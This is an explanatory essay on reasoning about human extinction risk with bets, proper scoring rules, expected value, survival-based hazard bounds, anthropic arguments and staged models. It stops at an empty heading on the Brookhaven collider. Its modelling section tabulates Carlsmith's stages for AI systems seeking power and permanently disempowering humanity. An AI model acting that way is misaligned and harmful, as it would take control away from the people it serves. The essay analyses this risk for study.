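# Can the possibility of human extinction be reasoned about with bets, forecasts and expected value?

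## What do betting and expected value need, and what does extinction take away?

Human extinction is the death of all humans. It will happen eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, so people who worry about it are worried about early extinction, perhaps within the next century or two. Researchers have studied possible causes, including asteroid impacts, engineered diseases, physics experiments and artificial intelligence, and some have estimated the risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviewed these estimates in *Extinction of the human species*, and they vary greatly by cause. One estimate, based on how long humans and their close ancestors have already survived, puts the risk from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 per year. The philosopher Toby Ord, considering all causes together, judged the chance of an "existential catastrophe" in the coming century to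 be about one in six.

People usually handle uncertain events with bets, scored forecasts and expected value calculations. They developed these tools for events like horse races and rain. People disagree about whether the tools still work for extinction, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how each tool works in ordinary cases.

### Extinction, catastrophe and credence

An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples that leave many people alive. The survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or an oppressive regime might take permanent control of the world. Extinction would leave nobody to settle a bet or check a forecast, whereas a global dictatorship would leave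 people who could try. They might struggle, because nobody living shortly after the takeover could be certain that it was permanent.

Anyone who writes a bet or a forecasting question about human extinction has to settle beforehand what counts as extinction. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that writers on the subject do not clearly agree about what "humanity" means. Greaves thinks it need not be a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* evolved into, or was replaced by, another species with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling. Some forecasting studies count a fall below a very small population, such as 5,000 people, as extinction.

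A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow thinks it will probably stay dry. A long-run frequency is the share of cases in which something happens, such as the share of April days on which it rains in a given town, and it does not depend on what anyone believes. The two often agree. A person who knows only that it rains there on 30% of April days would sensibly have a credence of 0.3 in rain on a given April day. But people also have credences about events with no meaningful long-run frequency, such as whether a particular suspect committed a crime. Ord's one in six is a credence, since there is no known group of comparable cases in which a sixth ended in extinction within a century.

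The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes another notion of probability, the degree to which the available evidence supports a claim, whatever anyone thinks. A detective uses this notion when asking how strongly the evidence points to the suspect. Most people who argue over the risk of extinction presumably want their credences to match the support the evidence gives.

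### Expected value

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it is worth 5 whatever the weather, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take it.

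The sizes of the values matter as well as their order. Suppose that carrying the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet is worth 2 and walking dry with free hands is worth 8. The ranking is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. In the same way, a calculation about extinction needs an estimate of how much worse extinction would be than a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, not just the judgement that it would be worse.

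One argument for choosing the option with the highest expected value is that good and bad luck average out over many choices, so a person who always chooses this way tends to end up ahead. Another argument starts from rules that a person's preferences ought to obey, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Mathematicians have proved that anyone who obeys a full set of such rules chooses as if they were maximising expected value, with value measured by their own preferences. This second argument doesn't depend on repeated choices, so it is more promising for extinction, though it will only persuade people who accept the rules.

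### How a bet is meant to reveal a belief

Calculating an expected value requires probabilities, but people's credences are private. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher writing in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti both proposed measuring them through bets. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. For someone with a credence of 0.2 in rain, the ticket has an expected value of 20p, so they should be glad to buy it for less or sell it for more. De Finetti defined a person's probability as the price at which they would trade in either direction. Having to name one price for both buying and selling discourages exaggeration, because someone who names 40p may have to pay that much for a ticket they think is worth 20p.

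A person's prices also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose someone prices a ticket on one horse at 40p, a ticket on a rival at 30p, and a ticket that pays if either of them wins at 60p. An opponent can buy the combined ticket from them for 60p and sell them the two separate tickets for 70p in total. Whichever horse wins, the payouts cancel, and the opponent keeps 10p. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a person whose credences obey the laws of probability is safe from one.

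However, avoiding a Dutch book is a weak test. One person may put the probability of extinction this century at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 2, and neither is open to a Dutch book if their other betting prices are consistent with that number. Consistency is not enough to make a credence good, because something also has to connect it with what happens.

### Calibration and scoring

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the things they call 10% likely happen. The American meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked calibration by grouping 85 rain forecasts by stated probability. It rained in 7% of cases when the stated probability was below 20%, and in only half when it was 80% or more. The forecasts separated wetter occasions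 from drier ones, but the high probabilities were much too high, and the forecasters could use the comparison to correct them.

If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing about tomorrow in particular. Brier wanted a score that would reward forecasters for distinguishing one day from another, and that they could not "play" by announcing something other than what they thought.

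His solution, now known as the Brier score, penalizes a forecast by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Brier's own formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it gave exactly twice this score, on a scale from 0 to 2. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions, the actual forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

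The reason that honesty pays takes only a little algebra. Let p be the forecaster's credence and q the number they report. By the forecaster's own lights, the event happens with probability p and the penalty is then (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which multiplies out to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster's report has no effect on the first part. The second part is zero when q = p and positive everywhere else, so the report with the smallest expected penalty is the true credence.

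If a forecaster's credence is 0.2, reporting 0.2 gives an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, while reporting 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens.

A scoring rule with this property is called proper, or strictly proper if the true credence is the only best report, as it is here (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. An exercise in the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) uses a penalty equal to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, instead of its square. Under that rule, the forecaster with a credence of 0.2 expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.2 but only 0.2 for reporting zero, so they minimise their expected penalty by calling the event impossible.

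Even the Brier score gives forecasters little incentive to be accurate about very unlikely events. A forecaster with a credence of 1 in 1,000 who reports zero adds only (0.001)², or one millionth, to their expected penalty. Estimates of extinction risk often differ by amounts like 1 in 1,000, and hardly anyone will work hard to avoid so small a penalty. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is much harsher, because the penalty for reporting zero is infinite if the event happens. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists the choice of scoring rule among ten challenges for forecasting tournaments about such risks, because forecasters have to make fine distinctions among very small probabilities. But no scoring rule helps if extinction leaves nobody to apply the penalty.

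### What extinction removes

Bets, forecasts and expected value rely on four things that are easy to overlook because rain and horse races supply them so reliably.

Betting and expected value rely on outcomes that repeat. Nobody can judge calibration from a single forecast, and the long-run argument for expected value applies only when similar bets are made many times. Humanity can die out only once, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that humans are so unlike other species that there are no similar extinctions to learn from.

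Bets and forecasts can be settled only if someone can observe the outcome. The living will only ever observe that extinction has not happened yet, so a forecaster who reports too low a risk never faces the penalty for it. Bet prices can also understate the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* explain that the price of a bet reflects the bettor's credence that the event will happen *and* that the prize will be paid, which may be far lower than their credence in the event itself if nobody can verify it.

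Inferring someone's credence from a bet assumes that the reward is worth the same to them whatever happens. During the solar eclipse of 11 August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. He could not have spent the money, so it would be rash to infer from the odds how likely he thought that was.

Betting needs stakes of ordinary size. De Finetti suggested keeping the prizes small, because a sum large enough to change someone's life distorts the price they will pay for a chance at it. The stakes can't be kept small when the subject is extinction. An expected-value calculation about it multiplies a small and poorly known probability by an enormous loss, so if the probability is ten times too high, the expected loss is too.

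The tools do not depend equally on these four things. A bet doesn't require repetition, since one race is enough to settle it, but it does require a winner who can use the money. Calibration requires repetition but no money. Expected value requires neither a witness nor a payment, so a person can calculate it for an event that nobody would survive. The calculation does require a probability from somewhere else, and bets and track records are two of the usual sources.

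### Meaning, estimation and decision

People arguing about the probability of extinction often fail to separate three questions that can have different answers: whether such a probability means anything, whether anyone can estimate it well, and whether it should guide decisions.

If a probability is a long-run frequency, "the probability that humans die out this century" means very little. De Finetti's definition also has trouble if it requires an actual trade, because an ordinary bet on extinction does not work. Other accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoid these problems. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach identify a credence with the odds a person regards as fair, whether or not they ever bet. Timothy Williamson, who is interested in how strongly the evidence supports a claim, thinks philosophers should resist the demand for a procedure to measure this. On either view, a probability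 of extinction is meaningful. The objection that nobody can ever check such a forecast is serious, but it concerns how much to trust the number.

Most of the difficulty is in estimating probabilities, and it varies with the hazard. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes some dangers as so rare that there is little evidence about them, and others as entirely new, so that researchers must rely on expert opinion. Still others combine several disasters, such as a nuclear war that leaves the survivors unable to divert an asteroid. The risk from asteroids alone is among the easier ones to estimate. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of those more than a kilometre across, which supports an estimate of about 1 in 120,000 that one of that size will hit Earth in the coming century. Whether such an impact would kill everyone is less certain. There is no comparable evidence for engineered pandemics or artificial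 intelligence, and Ord offers his own figures only as a guide to the right order of magnitude.

Even an excellent estimate of the probability of extinction would not settle what to do about it. The calculation also needs a value for extinction, and philosophers disagree about that value. Greaves notes that some doubt whether an early extinction would be enormously bad, or even bad at all. The calculation also needs a rule for combining the value with the probability, and expected value is only the best known of these rules. A poor estimate can still be useful. A government deciding whether to pay for another asteroid survey has to use the evidence it has, and it will either pay or not pay even if it refuses to name a probability.

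## What does humanity's survival so far tell us about the risk?

How long humans have survived is evidence about the risk of extinction, even though there are no past human extinctions to count. If the risk had been high throughout, humans would probably have died out long ago.

### How survival limits the risk

The annual hazard is the probability that extinction happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard has been the same every year, at μ, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − μ. The chance of surviving T years in a row is (1 − μ)^T, which is almost exactly e^(−μT) when μ is small. With a hazard of 1 in 100,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−2), or about 14%.

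Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) applied this formula to *Homo sapiens* in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. Fossils from Ethiopia suggest that the species has existed for at least about 200,000 years. If the hazard from natural causes had been 1 in 87,000 a year, humans would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long. At 1 in 14,000 a year, they would have had about one chance in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true hazard is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Over a century, those limits come to about 1 in 870 and 1 in 140.

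A longer record gives tighter limits. A fossil from Morocco suggests that our species is 315,000 years old, which lowers the two limits to 1 in 137,000 and 1 in 23,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago lowers the "probable" limit to 1 in 870,000. That calculation assumes that people today face no more natural danger than their distant ancestors did. It also counts the genus as a survivor, although several species in it, including the Neanderthals, died out.

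The 10% is the probability that humans would survive this long if the hazard were 1 in 87,000, not the probability that the hazard exceeds 1 in 87,000. Working out the second probability also requires a view of how likely the different hazards were to begin with. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a hazard of 1 in 14,000 is a thousand times as likely as a hazard of one in a million. Humans had an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years under the low hazard and about a one-in-a-million chance under the high one, so their survival favours the low hazard by roughly 800,000 to 1. That person should now think the low hazard about 800 times as likely as the high one. Someone who started out believing in a hazard of 1 in 87,000 could much more easily keep that belief, because survival favours the low hazard over it by only about 8 to 1.

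The hazard doesn't need to have been exactly constant. If it varied, the calculation limits its average over the whole period.

### Other evidence on natural hazards

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against other species and against the frequency of disasters. The highest fossil-based estimate they cite for the typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which gives any one species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction each year. Extinct human relatives usually lasted longer than *Homo sapiens* has so far, with a median of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions are far rarer, with 18 known in the past 541 million years. This evidence is consistent with a natural extinction risk well below 1 in 87,000 per year.

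By one estimate, a volcanic eruption that throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happens about every 17,000 years. That is more often than the 1 in 87,000 limit would allow if each one killed everybody, so evidently they do not. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Some researchers think Toba nearly wiped out humanity, but most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. The volcanic events that geologists have linked to mass extinctions are much larger and happen only once every 20 to 30 million years.

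### Why the limit does not cover new dangers

An average extinction risk over 200,000 years can hide a steep rise in the last eighty. People have had nuclear weapons only since 1945, so the survival of Stone Age hunters is no evidence about the risk from these weapons, or from the even more devastating ones that ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks further breakthroughs will probably make possible.

The record since 1945 is too short to tell us much about the risk. If the risk of extinction were 1% a year, extinction would be more likely than not within a century, yet humans would still have had about a 44% chance of surviving from 1945 to 2026. Even at 1 in 35 a year, they would have had a 10% chance. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, compares this period with humanity's longer record using an engineering rule of thumb for things that have never failed, which estimates the chance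 of failure as 1 divided by three times the number of trials. Counting each year as a trial, the rule gives about 2 in a million a year for 200,000 years without an extinction, and about 4 in 1,000 a year for the 77 years from 1945 to 2022. The second figure is so much higher only because the period is so much shorter, and the rule would give nearly the same figure for a harmless invention of the same age, such as the microwave oven.

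Estimates of the nuclear risk therefore have to come from other sources. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if just one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, Kennedy's lower figure implies a risk of extinction that year of about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the annual risk from all natural causes combined. The one in a thousand is only an illustration, as nobody knows the real figure. People survive near misses like this one, so they can count them and settle bets on them, but estimating the risk of extinction from near misses takes a further guess.

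Baum thinks that even the limit on natural hazards is less reassuring than it looks, because modern people depend on global trade and infrastructure that could fail in a disaster their ancestors would have survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that some natural hazards may have become worse. A new disease can travel by air, and one country might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. But they calculate that a natural disease would pose a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year only if modern conditions had multiplied the old risk by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870. Humans are also far more numerous and widespread than they used to be, so they are harder to wipe out. Baum's objection is stronger for the collapse of civilisation, because civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and global civilisation is much younger.

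### The anthropic shadow

Anyone alive to check will find that humanity has not gone extinct, whether the risk was high or low. Some researchers therefore doubt that humanity's survival so far can show that the risk is low. This is an example of an observation selection effect, in which the evidence people can see is not a fair sample because some outcomes would have left nobody to see them.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculated how much survivors could underestimate the risk of a catastrophe. The "shadow" is the set of catastrophes that people cannot find in their own past because they would not have survived them. In their example, an eruption like Toba's has an even chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have one chance in ten of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive it on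 50 of them. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 inhabited planets, and one in eleven of these has an eruption in its past. Survivors who took one in eleven as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, because the true chance is one in two.

Deadlier events make the gap wider. If nobody ever survives an eruption, every inhabited planet has no eruptions in its record, however common they are. For events like that, Ćirković and colleagues write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They extend the criticism to safety reports on particle colliders that cite the long survival of the Earth or the solar system. They are less worried about estimates that don't rely on Earth's own history. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of a black hole hitting Earth from what they know of the surrounding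 stars.

### Thomas's reply

The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the factor of 5.5 but thinks Ćirković and colleagues draw the wrong conclusion from it. The calculation assumes the same known eruption rate for all 1,000 planets and shows what sort of past their survivors will see. But a geologist on Earth knows the past and has to infer the eruption rate from it. Thomas argues that such a geologist has two pieces of evidence that cancel out.

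Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in eleven, and people have a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. The geologist finds a single eruption in the past eleven periods. People are about 280 times as likely to survive all eleven periods if the rate is one in eleven. Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the rate is one in two. Ćirković and colleagues focus on the factor of four and leave out the factor of 280. Together, the two factors favour the lower rate by about 70 to 1. One head in eleven coin tosses would be equally strong evidence that the chance of heads was one in eleven rather than one in two. So the geologist can treat the eruptions like coin tosses and, given a long enough record, use the observed frequency as a good estimate of the true one.

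Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies Earth's history. Jill would have been alive even if a volcano had killed everyone on Earth, so she has no selection effect to correct for and can take humanity's survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, a human, knows the same facts about Earth and Mars. The only relevant difference is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill", and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

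The idea of an anthropic shadow is appealing partly because of an analogy with fishing. If a net has six-inch holes, a fisher who catches only large fish learns little about how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas replies that it depends on why the net has large holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in that particular pond, the holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, humanity's survival is evidence about eruptions, and it would be a mistake to set it aside before starting the calculation.

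The dispute is over whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Ćirković and colleagues take that existence as given and compare Earth's record only with the records of other survivors. A defender of this approach could say that there are many inhabited planets, and that people should reason as if picked at random from those who have reached the same stage of history. But the defender would then have to explain what counts as the same stage, and why people at earlier stages should be left out. Thomas makes assumptions too. One is that "I am Jack" and "I am Jill" are equally likely whatever the eruption rate. Another, which Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute, is that people in ordinary situations should match their credences to known chances, even when the outcome affects how many people will exist.

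Thomas's argument seems stronger, at least where people have to act on their estimates. Suppose one of two mountain passes kills five travellers in six and the other kills one in six. A traveller who doesn't know which is which picks one at random, gets across, and then has to go back. Their survival is evidence that they took the safer pass, so they have a 72% chance of surviving the second crossing if they return the same way, against 28% if they switch.

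The underlying theory is unsettled. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), a paper on the search for life elsewhere in the universe, proposes that people should take into account both that they exist and that they were "selected" from a pool of possible observers whose data nobody analysed.

### How much difference it makes

The dispute has little effect on the survival limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered the possibility that a species must reach some further stage, such as language or science, before it can study its own past. If it reaches that stage by chance, with the same probability every year, the limit of 1 in 87,000 loosens to 1 in 53,000 at worst, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. The correction is small because a species at high risk of extinction has little time to reach that stage. If a species typically dies out within a thousand years, it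 will produce scientists only if it does so very quickly, and those scientists, unlike human ones, will find that their species is young.

The limit fails only if science must take almost 200,000 years to develop, so that no species could have developed it sooner. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe, so the timetable was apparently not fixed. Thomas thinks they did not need to correct their calculation at all. In the adjusted version, they assume from the start that humans survived long enough to become scientists, which leaves out some of the evidence that the hazard is low. When that evidence is included, the original limits hold even if science does take a fixed time.

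### Using the age of the Earth

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, accepted the selection objection and looked for evidence that it did not affect. They considered catastrophes that would permanently sterilise or destroy a planet. For many of these, other objects in space provide such evidence. Mercury and Neptune, for example, have not turned into black holes, and humans would still be here to notice if they had. The exception is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, so nobody could see it coming or observe a place where it had already happened.

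For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such catastrophes happen on average once every τ years, a region of space has a probability of e^(−t/τ) of lasting until time t. When τ is short, few regions last long enough to form planets late, so most observers will live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom took an existing model of when habitable planets formed and multiplied the number of planets formed at each date by this survival probability. They did not need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because that delay reduces the number of surviving planets by the same proportion for every formation date.

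Earth's late formation is evidence that vacuum decay is rare. If the average time between such catastrophes, τ, were less than 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth or later. If it were less than 1.1 billion years, fewer than one in a thousand would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the rate at no more than about one catastrophe per billion years.

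In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected to applying this reasoning to planetary catastrophes in general. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. If asteroids are equally dangerous to old and new planets, Earth's late formation is no evidence of how common asteroids are. The argument works only for catastrophes that would also have stopped the planet from forming, such as vacuum decay. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date for vacuum decay alone.

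Thomas would instead count the whole 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang directly as evidence of safety, which raises the 95% limit on τ from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years. Either way, the risk is tiny on a human timescale. But these limits don't cover nuclear war, or a natural plague that killed every human and spared other species.

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument uses the number of people born so far to reach a much gloomier conclusion. Suppose an urn contains either 10 or 100 numbered balls, and someone draws number 3 at random. That draw is ten times as likely if there are only 10 balls, so it is evidence for the smaller number. The philosopher John Leslie argued that a person alive today is like that ball. Roughly 50 billion people were born before them, which would be surprisingly few if trillions were still to come, so they should raise their estimate of the chance that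 humanity will end soon. Mark Greenberg, reviewing Leslie's book in the London Review of Books, objected that nobody drew today's people at random from all humans past and future. Anyone who considers the question now is certain to be alive now, whether humanity has a century left or a million years. Another reply is the self-indication assumption, which holds that a person's existence is evidence that many people exist. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated guide to the literature, lists a proof that this assumption exactly cancels the doomsday argument. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) rejects the assumption, still defends the argument, and puts the annual risk of a global catastrophe above 0.2%. That figure depends on treating people alive today as a random sample of everyone who will ever live, and Greenberg's objection is a good reason to reject that premise.

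## Can the risk be calculated from a model?

Humanity's long survival provides little evidence about dangers that are only a few decades old, so many researchers estimate those risks with a model. They start from things they can measure or at least guess, such as how often laboratory workers catch the diseases they study, and calculate how likely a catastrophe is.

### Ten methods compared

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) compares ten methods for estimating the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. It draws on 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard and rates each method on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the little evidence there is. Uncertainty is how well it deals with doubt, including whether researchers can state how unsure they are. Accessibility is whether a small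 research group could use it, and utility is whether the results would help anyone set policy or explain the risk.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
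| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert panels | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument, use almost no evidence about particular hazards. The next four methods build models from evidence, and the last five collect people's judgements. In the review, 45% of the sources relied at least partly on judgement, including every source on artificial intelligence.

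The simplest models extend a historical record. For instance, researchers count the deaths in past attacks with biological weapons and assume that deadlier attacks become rarer according to a fixed formula. They then use the formula to estimate the chance of an attack worse than any on record, although they have no data to check it at that scale. Beard and colleagues report that J. J. Love compared two such estimates for extreme solar storms and would say only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

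Adapting a large scientific model, such as a climate model, scored best for quality and worst for accessibility. But scientists mostly design these models to predict ordinary outcomes, and when a run ends in catastrophe, they disagree about whether the result reflects a real risk or a fault in the model.

Beard and colleagues found no single best method overall and wanted researchers to use structured expert panels more. Their sharpest criticism was that researchers keep using weak estimates when better ones exist. For example, one estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is higher than most others, and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic, but writers on existential risk still cite it widely.

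Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel made an earlier comparison of methods for estimating extinction risk in 2013. They thought no existing estimate came from a suitably rigorous method, and recommended giving the results of several methods to a panel of experts, who would judge the overall risk. Beard and colleagues worry that this would blend the approaches and lose what was distinctive in each.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied to the survey in 2020 in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He noted that, in the survey's ratings, methods that are easier to use tend to give poorer results. He also objected that most of the survey's estimates were not really estimates of existential catastrophe, because they left out severity. The probability that a nuclear war destroys civilisation is the probability of the war multiplied by the probability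 that it would be severe enough to do so. The second probability depends on how the survivors would cope, which is studied in a different field from the causes of war.

The three authors accepted that quality takes effort, but argued that researchers could easily do better on both counts. For example, stating how uncertain an estimate is takes little work, yet many of the estimates they surveyed gave no indication of uncertainty. They also noted that what counts as an "existential catastrophe" is partly a value judgement, so research on severity alone cannot settle the threshold.

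Baum doubts that a number is always necessary. A measure that would reduce a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking, whatever the size of the risk.

### Multiplying the stages

Baum's formula has two stages, and many models have more. The probability that A, B and C all happen is

P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

where P(B|A) means the probability of B if A has happened. The method is attractive because each stage may be more familiar than the final disaster. Nobody has seen a laboratory start a global pandemic with an artificially altered flu virus, but laboratory workers do infect themselves, and there are records of it.

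Researchers can break a risk into familiar stages and still disagree about its size. Two groups of scientists estimated the risk from such flu research with the same simple model, in which a worker catches the virus and the safeguards then fail to contain it. Beard and colleagues note that their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six stages to estimate the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The table shows his figures, followed by the same figures each shifted by ten percentage points (or five, where ten would take the figure above 100%).

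| Stage, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI agents become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
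| They permanently disempower almost everyone | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 1.6% | 12.7% |

It would be hard to defend 40% over 30% or 50%, yet these small changes make an eightfold difference to the result. Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10% by May 2022. Someone convinced by the past five years of progress that the first stage is practically certain would get 7.9% using his other figures.

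The two outer columns assume that every figure is wrong in the same direction. Independent errors would partly cancel, and Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying all the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty. But one person's errors at different stages may well not be independent, since someone who underestimates how hard it is to build safe AI probably also underestimates how hard it is to stop unsafe AI.

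It is also easy to forget that the probability of each stage should assume the earlier stages have happened. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, many precautions have failed, so the next stage is more likely than it looks from today. Forgetting this makes the product too low, and the error grows with the number of stages. Even ten stages at 90% each multiply to only about 35%. A single chain also leaves out every other route to the same disaster.

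Engineers deal with multiple routes to a disaster by drawing a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works backwards through its possible causes. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 times, independently. If a disaster requires both to fail, its probability is 1 in 10,000, and if either failure is enough, it is about 1 in 50. But if one power cut would disable both safeguards, the 1 in 10,000 may be far too low. A Bayesian network, which records how the probability of each event depends on others, handles such connections better, but somebody has to supply those probabilities.

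Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used a fault tree to study accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) quote the result as a 90% range from 0.001% to 7% a year. They think policymakers may ignore the risk because the range is so wide, even though its high upper end is a reason to take the risk seriously.

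### When the argument is wrong

Even a precise calculation can rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered what to believe when a safety report calculates a very small risk. The report gives the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Calling the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

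Suppose the risk calculated in the report is one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The first part of the formula comes to about 10⁻⁹ and the second to 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the calculated risk were 10%, the same correction would hardly change it.

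The chance that the report contains a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Even though lives depend on the arithmetic, hospital staff get doses wrong about 1–2% of the time.

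Correct arithmetic doesn't help if the model or the theory behind it is inadequate. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew about heating from radioactive decay.

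A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than the report calculated, but a risk of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. *Probing the Improbable* acknowledges that its own argument could also be flawed. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in the example would still be about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the calculated figure.

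The probability of a catastrophe if the argument failed is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues were asked whether their reasoning would also forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They replied that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. One could also reply that people had no reason to fear pencils to begin with, so a mistake in a proof that pencils are safe would not be alarming. The correction depends on how worried a sensible person would be without the safety report, and people disagree about that for particle colliders.

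### The Brookhaven collider

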